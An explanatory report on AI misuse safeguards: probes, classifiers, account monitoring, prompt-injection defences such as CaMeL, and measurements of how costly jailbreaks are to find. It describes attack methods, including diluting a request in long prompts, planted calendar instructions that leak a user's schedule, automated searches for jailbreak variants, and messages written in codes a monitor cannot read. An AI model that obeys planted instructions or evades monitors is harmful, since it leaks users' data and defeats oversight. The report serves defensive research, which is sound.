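A bounty programme also doesn't attract the strongest attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

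### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind independently developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes that did well on short prompts failed on long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a harmful request in the middle of several large programs.

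The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, while every harmless token scores −1. On its own, the request averages 10. Once the whole prompt exceeds 550 tokens, the average falls below zero and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt can still dilute them. If each harmless token had a thousandth of the weight of a harmful one, 900,000 harmless tokens would still have 18 times the total weight of the 50 harmful ones.

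Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers take a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and use the highest of these averages.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
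| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

All four were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. A longer context window can therefore weaken a safeguard even if nothing else about the model changes, much as it made many-shot jailbreaking possible. Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers doesn't cover this problem, because the researchers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens.

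Kramár and colleagues also found that a cascade worked best. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since deployed probes in its public Gemini products.

When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the ten-token probe still missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their error rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they studied only inputs, and in a field where attackers and defenders ask very similar questions. Both companies arrived at the same design, in which a probe that adds almost no compute runs on all traffic, with a more compute-intensive model behind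 it.

### The price of a false alarm

If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks 1,000 of them. At a rate of 0.01%, it blocks 100.

Suppose ten harmful requests also arrive each day and the classifier catches nine. At the higher rate, 9 of 1,009 blocked requests are harmful (0.9%), compared with 9 of 109 (about 8%) at the lower rate. So even a very accurate classifier is wrong about most of the requests it blocks if harmful requests are rare. A block alone is weak evidence against a user, and a company that investigated each one would spend nearly all its effort on innocent people.

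A second check reduces the number of refusals. Out of a million requests, Anthropic's probe would pass about 55,000 on to the second check, and the final system would refuse about 500. If the probe refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would refuse all 55,000.

False alarms are also concentrated among people whose work resembles an attack. Google's ten-token probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. When Kramár and colleagues chose its threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, but they weighted a false alarm on a security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

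Developers can accept more false alarms when a successful jailbreak would do more harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only material within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic kept the margin wide. It triggers fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5.

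A wide margin can block legitimate research, as it did in biology. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced these blocks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

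When a classifier blocks a request, the user often gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and tells users when it switches models. At first, it hid some restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised, made them visible, and warned that false positives might increase as it adapted the classifiers to new threats. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%.

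### Patching and monitoring

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes earlier tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of them by automatically improving a weaker attack. Unlike ordinary attackers, they had access to the classifiers' scores, details of the design and versions of the model without safeguards. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring the safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

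Anthropic now says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. It tries instead to make jailbreaks hard to find, to limit what each one lets an attacker do, and to fix gaps in the safeguards before many people can exploit them. It also relies on access controls, on training the model itself to refuse, and on later analysis of usage records.

In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Their report had led to the model's temporary withdrawal. The classifier was ready within about two weeks and blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure is for a known attack and may not hold for variants of it. KataGo's developer, for example, had stopped the original ring attack but not its variants.

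Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little that was new. The company has since worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

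To fix new jailbreaks quickly, a developer has to learn about them. Anthropic pays for reports through HackerOne and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article, describes research in which one of its writers combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. With so many jailbreaks to find, a developer can't assume that whoever finds one first will report it.

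Monitoring accounts helps against attackers who don't report what they find, because a search for a jailbreak usually produces many failures first. Suppose each request has a 0.05% chance of triggering a block if it comes from an ordinary user and a 5% chance if it comes from an attacker who is still experimenting. Over 100 requests, the attacker would trigger five blocks on average and the ordinary user 0.05. If the provider reviewed every account with at least three blocks, it would review about 88% of such attackers and only about 1 in 50,000 ordinary users.

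Real false alarms are less evenly spread across users, so a toxicologist might trigger three blocks in an afternoon. An attacker can also split attempts across many accounts, or develop the jailbreak on another model and then succeed on the first try. Monitoring is therefore most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Once a working one is circulating, its users may never trigger a block, so the provider has to change the classifier.

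## Prompt injection in AI agents and defences built into the system

In a prompt injection, the account belongs to an honest user and the attacker is a stranger whose text the model reads, so closing the account doesn't stop the attacker. The attack also doesn't need to involve a forbidden subject. A classifier that looks for help with weapons won't stop an agent from forwarding a calendar, which is a routine task for office assistants.

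Suppose an assistant can read a user's calendar and send email. The user types "send today's schedule to my boss" and gives the boss's address. One of today's entries is a meeting invitation from a stranger, and its description contains an instruction to send a copy of the schedule to an outside address. The model receives the request and the invitation as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably marks the request as an instruction and the invitation as information. If the model follows both instructions, the stranger gets the schedule, and the user may see only a note that the boss has received it.

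A chatbot without tools could do little with the same invitation beyond writing a misleading summary. Connecting it to email and a calendar makes each successful attack more harmful, because it then has private data to leak and a way to send it. It also expands the pool of possible attackers from the people who use the assistant to everyone who can send them an invitation. Anthropic considers any agent that can both read private data and act for the user to be exposed. If a stranger sends the invitation to 1,000 users and it works 0.5% of the time, about five schedules leak. Because the stranger tries only once per user, no account shows a suspicious series of failures.

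### The first account of the attack

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it puts fetched text into a prompt. Reading a web page is then rather like running a program that a stranger wrote.

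They showed this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page affected the assistant when a user had that page open, even if the user couldn't see the text. They also predicted that planted text could spread like a computer worm, since an assistant that reads and sends email can pass the text on to other assistants. They reported working examples rather than success rates.

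Criminals have since started developing tools for the attack, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Chrome extension and the memory that an agent keeps between tasks.

### AgentDojo

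To compare defences, researchers need a test in which agents do realistic work while under attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one with four simulated environments. Each has its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
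| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In the office example, an assistant that stops work when it sees the strange invitation would keep the attack success rate low, but it would also lower its utility under attack because the boss would get no schedule.

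A program computes the scores by inspecting the environment afterwards, for instance to check whether an email went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

The benchmark's standard attack is a message that addresses the model and the user by name and presents the attacker's task as something the agent must do first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with the right names, but in only about 23% when either name was wrong. Researchers can also add new attacks to the benchmark, so they can test each defence with attacks adapted to it, as Nasr and colleagues did in their retest.

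The models in the original experiments are long out of date, but one of the defences led towards later designs. Before reading any untrusted text, the agent chose the tools it would need, and the system switched off the rest. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. If the user asks only how many meetings there are today, the agent needs the calendar but not email, so instructions hidden in a stranger's invitation can't make it send anything. Sending the schedule to the boss does require email, and the hidden instructions could make the agent use the same tool to write to the stranger. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack.

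### How CaMeL handles the office request

CaMeL fixes what the agent will do with its tools as well as which tools it may use. Google DeepMind researchers led by Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines an idea of Simon Willison's, to split the work between two language models, with a much older technique for controlling where information may flow. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use a request much like the office example to explain designs of this kind. CaMeL would handle that request in five steps:

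1. A planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails or calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has another model turn the entries into a list, and emails the list to the address the user typed.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. It fetches the calendar entries, including the stranger's invitation. The planning model never sees them and can refer to them only by a name such as "schedule".
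3. A second model reads the entries and writes the list. This model can't call any tools, so if it obeys the invitation, it can only return the wrong text.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. The list came from the calendar, which contains text from outsiders, and the address came from the user.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the action and the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow calendar data to go only to addresses that the user typed. The boss's address passes, so the interpreter sends the email.

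The stranger gets nothing, because the program contains no line that sends a second email.

The labels matter more if the user leaves out the address and says that it is in the boss's latest email. The planning model then adds a line in which the second model looks for the address. A stranger who can send an email that passes for the boss's can now supply a different address without changing the program at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, therefore distinguishes control-flow attacks, which change the agent's actions, from data-flow attacks, which change the values that go into those actions. Separating the two models stops control-flow attacks, but stopping data-flow attacks takes labels and rules. In the usual way of tracking information, a value c that the program computes from a and b gets the label

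label(c) = label(a) ∪ label(b)

so it keeps a record of every source that influenced it. The address in this version has the label "inbox", and the rule stops the email or asks the user to confirm it.

### What the design guarantees

An ordinary agent chooses each action based on both the user's request and everything it reads while it works, so the right text in what it reads might trigger any action its tools allow. CaMeL's program depends only on the user's request, so nothing the agent reads can add a line to it. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole design and can make unlimited attempts, the conditions under which most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' retest failed. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) names this guarantee as the main difference between system-level designs and detectors or fine-tuning. It traces the approach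 to operating systems, where a program that handles untrusted input can reach sensitive functions only through a narrow interface.

The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of the email. The stranger's invitation can still get the second model to leave out a meeting or add a sentence asking the boss to approve a payment. It could also insert new instructions for the boss's own assistant. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's description includes an instruction to always choose that hotel. The agent performs exactly the actions the user wanted and still gives a bad answer.

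The user's request also has to be trustworthy. If the user pastes text from a website into it, any instructions planted in that text reach the planning model directly.

Somebody also has to write the rules. If they are too loose, the false address gets through, and if they are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for confirmation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions. Good rules can work well. According to *NOMOS* (2026), the developers of Progent, the rule-checking tool that Narisetty and colleagues tested, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 0% with rules they wrote by hand. In another configuration, they reached 1.0%, but task completion fell by about three percentage points. The developers knew the benchmark when they wrote the rules, whereas an office worker would have to anticipate attacks that nobody has tried yet. *NOMOS*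 describes a way to compile an organisation's written policy into rules and check them for errors before the agent runs, which would spare the user some of this work.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All of them follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The table shows how four of them apply to the office assistant.

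| Design | How the assistant works | What the stranger's invitation can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before it reads the calendar | The text of the email |
| Separate reader for each entry | Asks an isolated model one yes-or-no question about each entry | Whether that entry is on the list |
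| Two models | Handles untrusted text only by name, while a model without tools reads it | The text of the email |

The action selector is the safest and the least useful, since it can't summarise the calendar. Using a separate reader for each entry limits the damage to one line of the schedule, but it only works for tasks that break into small questions with short answers.

In other designs, the agent chooses its actions as it goes, and the system checks each one before it happens. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes some that check whether a proposed action serves the user's task and others in which a second model writes rules for each request. These designs are more flexible, but if the checker is a language model, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

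### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from planning ahead, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The plan does need some flexibility. To tell regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant has to plan an email to a list of people before it knows who is on the list. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer use the result of one query to decide whether it needs another.

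The office assistant would have the same problem if the user said "do whatever my boss asks for in her latest email". A program written before the assistant reads that email can't contain the right actions. The assistant can refuse, or it can replan after reading the email and give up the guarantee. AgentDojo contains few tasks like this, so a design can score well on it and still be frustrating to use. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which plans have to change and some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignores all third-party instructions would fail those tasks.

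The actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen seem especially hard to plan in advance, since each click depends on what is visible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model write one program, including all loops and branches, before the system processes any screenshots. A separate vision model then describes the screenshots, and a redundancy check stops the run if it detects an attack. An attacker can't add actions to this program, but a misleading screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch.

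Coding agents are another difficult case. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two rule-based defences on an agent that writes free-form shell commands. One was a version of Progent, and the other was a simplified gate that kept CaMeL's idea of rules fixed by the user's request, but not its separate models or interpreter. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the undefended agent. A model trained with MetaSecAlign's method did lower the rate measurably. The experiment didn't test the full CaMeL system, but it does show that fixed rules alone don't help much when the agent's ordinary work is so varied. A coding agent has to install packages, edit files and run programs, so rules loose enough to allow that work probably let many attacks through too.

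### How often injections succeed in 2026

Agents that can't follow a fixed plan rely on the model itself to resist prompt injection. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people attacked 13 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios and their models were among those attacked, so the competition was not independent of the developers. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

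The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario, and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against Gemini, they made about 530 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in all 37. These attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted the model to take. An attacker without those advantages, such as a stranger sending a calendar invitation, would usually succeed less often.

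More capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. In the AgentDojo experiments of 2024, more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. Neither result supports a general rule about how capability affects robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a graduate-level science test, but attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

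Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on other models too. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has found a way past the most robust model can therefore reuse it against most others. The organisers concluded that agents need system-level defences as well as better training.

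Anthropic tests newer models on 1,804 attacks from competitions like this one. According to its September 2026 system card, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the attacker's chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. These attacks are static, and the results depend heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. Claude Opus 5's rate at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in its own July system card to 4.8% in the September one, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic had changed how its classifiers took part in the test.

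Anthropic's other tests show how much the results depend on the setting and the attacker. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 with extended thinking. The coding and computer-use attackers had trained on the test scenarios, while the browser attacks were developed against an older Claude model.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
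|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding test, the safeguards stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two more scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to work. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface follow the same pattern. The attack success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, and still reached 57.1% with them.

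Fable 5.1's high rate of successful attacks in the coding test came entirely from requests passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier for cyberattacks redirected about 64% of requests to that model, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier had thus made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5 in the coding test, where 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, but less robust when operating a computer, where the rates were 2.25% for Sonnet 5 and 0.18% for Opus 5. A company choosing a model for an office assistant would therefore need results for the tools that the assistant will use.

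OpenAI publishes attack success rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for the smaller Luna when the instructions are in material the agent reads, and about 0.05% for Sol when the user types them. But in tests Anthropic reported in July, Luna was about twice as vulnerable as Sol at fifteen attempts, so even how two models from the same company rank depends on the set of attacks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which followed Sol, is significantly more robust to prompt injection.

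### Training on more varied attacks

When developers retrain a model on injections that have worked, a larger collection doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One attacker found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three new methods.

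The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst test, the attacker succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The difference is small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers' explanation is that an automated attacker tends to find one trick and reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist only a few techniques.

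The researchers then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to ask before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against the retrained models. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. Zorz adds that the retrained Qwen model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. The difference is only three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but it suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to stop whenever a text looked suspicious.

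Training of this kind could also help inside CaMeL. The model that reads the calendar can't send anything to the stranger, but it still writes the text that goes to the boss, and the interpreter can't check whether that text is true.

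## Testing successive model releases

CaMeL's guarantee holds whichever language model runs inside it. Most other safeguards depend on a particular model and the classifiers around it, and developers replace both several times a year, so a test result may be out of date within months. Attack success rates are hard to compare between releases because they depend heavily on the set of attacks used. Two organisations have therefore measured the work needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the hours an expert needs, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimates the cost in dollars.

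### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI's testers pose as attackers and time how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak that works across a range of prohibited requests. The jailbreak must also get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding such a jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one.

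Part of the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours came from having to invent a new attack. The expert broke the older model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes cover only finding and applying it. If somebody published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes to break the newer model.

Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Each model gets a single figure, so one lucky idea can change that figure a lot. His team also develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so it can do more in an hour than it used to. Comparisons over time may therefore understate how much safeguards have improved. A novice would take far longer than an expert and might not be able to use the model's answers.

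By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Better safeguards had made these jailbreaks take longer to find, which gives a provider that monitors accounts more chances to notice the attacker.

### Differences within and between models

The 7-hour figure applies to one of the most heavily defended topics. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also vary between companies, with some of the latest models taking his team about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

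AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and where it uses them. A monitoring model trained to detect requests about biological weapons won't detect requests for help with fraud. Topics with few legitimate uses are also easier to guard, because a strict filter blocks little legitimate work. AISI found some harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak, even within a guarded topic.

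General ability explains little of the difference in robustness between models. AISI compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation of about 0.31 is the same strength as in the 2026 prompt-injection competition. Robustness often improves with model size within one family, but models from different companies also differ greatly in safety training and classifiers.

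A more capable model can be easier to attack if the developer doesn't also upgrade its defences. AISI gives the example of an attacker who writes to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. The main model answers the request, and the monitor doesn't detect anything wrong.

### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures cost by searching automatically for universal jailbreaks and counting how many it finds. The search, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), covers five domains: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, and explosive threats.

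1. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the rest add something to it, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a follow-up message. The blocks combine into more than 100 million variants.
2. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.
3. They tried each variant on eight harmful requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least four.
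4. They retested the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on at least half.
5. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

Most variants fail on the first eight requests, so the researchers can test many of them without paying for the full set each time. If testing one variant costs c on average and a share p of variants turn out to be universal jailbreaks, an attacker has to test about 1/p variants to find one, at a cost of roughly

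cost ≈ c / p

For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants were universal, so an attacker would need to test about 16 to find one. At the estimated total cost of $58, each test would cost about $3.65. These figures are approximate because FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for variants that are nearly the same.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-made variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
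|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

A failed search gives only a lower limit on the cost. If none of 1,000 variants works, the true share of working variants is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333. At Grok's price of $3.65 per variant, that would cost about $1,200. The rest of the $14,000 presumably comes from higher prices per query and from the corrections. The costs differ more than 240-fold, but the counts alone show only that a random variant is at least 21 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5 as on the two strongest models.

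*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains, and those found by random search tended to work in only one. Finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

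These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but no particular skill. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would need only one or two tries against Grok 4.5 and two or three against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's variants worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so a cheap random search seems to predict well where a skilled attacker would succeed.

The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Compared with those labels, the automatic graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The large counts for Grok suggest that the graders miss fewer of the clearest successes, but some jailbreaks probably fell just below the threshold.

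FAR.AI argues that an attacker can try another model when one refuses, so public safety depends on the least guarded model available. The argument is strongest when the two models are about equally capable, because an attacker who has to switch to a much less capable model loses some of the dangerous help the first could have provided.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activations, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

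Several companies already use such defences in their products, so a developer whose model can be broken by simple attacks that competitors' models withstand can't blame a lack of known methods. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that passes has withstood only a limited set of simple attacks and may still fail against others.

Passing the standard also doesn't show that a model can withstand adaptive attacks, which the first version leaves out because they cost too much to run at this scale. The standard doesn't cover other kinds of misuse, such as fraud, or harm that a model causes without being attacked. All the tests were plain conversations, so they don't show how an agent with tools would behave. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct.

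FAR.AI suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be a reasonable minimum for a chatbot, but a buyer of an office agent would also need tests for prompt injection. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should also make it harder for developers to fit their safeguards to a fixed list.

### Newer models that were easier to break

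A new version can be safer in one domain and weaker in another. FAR.AI's red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

Old attacks can also carry over unchanged. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that was worded plainly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes to apply. Two attacks that the researchers prepared themselves, in about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6%. The jailbroken model did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. Running the published attack before release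 would have revealed the problem.

The most detailed comparison of versions comes from Nicola Franco at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. His paper *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* first appeared in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and he added Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco tested all three models with two attacks on each of 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrites the request once, without using any reply from the target. In the tree search, the language model writes several versions and develops the most promising ones based on the target's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

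| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, if the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, if the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

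Attacks succeeded most often overall against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. With more than 15,000 attempts per model, chance can't explain differences of this size. Much of the gap in the tree search results comes from how often each model replied. Fable 5 gave an empty reply to nearly half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When it did reply, the tree search succeeded almost as often as against Opus 4.8. But against the persuasion attack, Fable 5.1 remained far weaker even when Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply.

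The attacker also changed between the two rounds. Franco used one open model from the Qwen series against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rate of both attacks about equally, whereas most of the increase was in persuasion. This argument isn't fully convincing, because a single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it, while a search can recover from a poor first draft. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size, and says that rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

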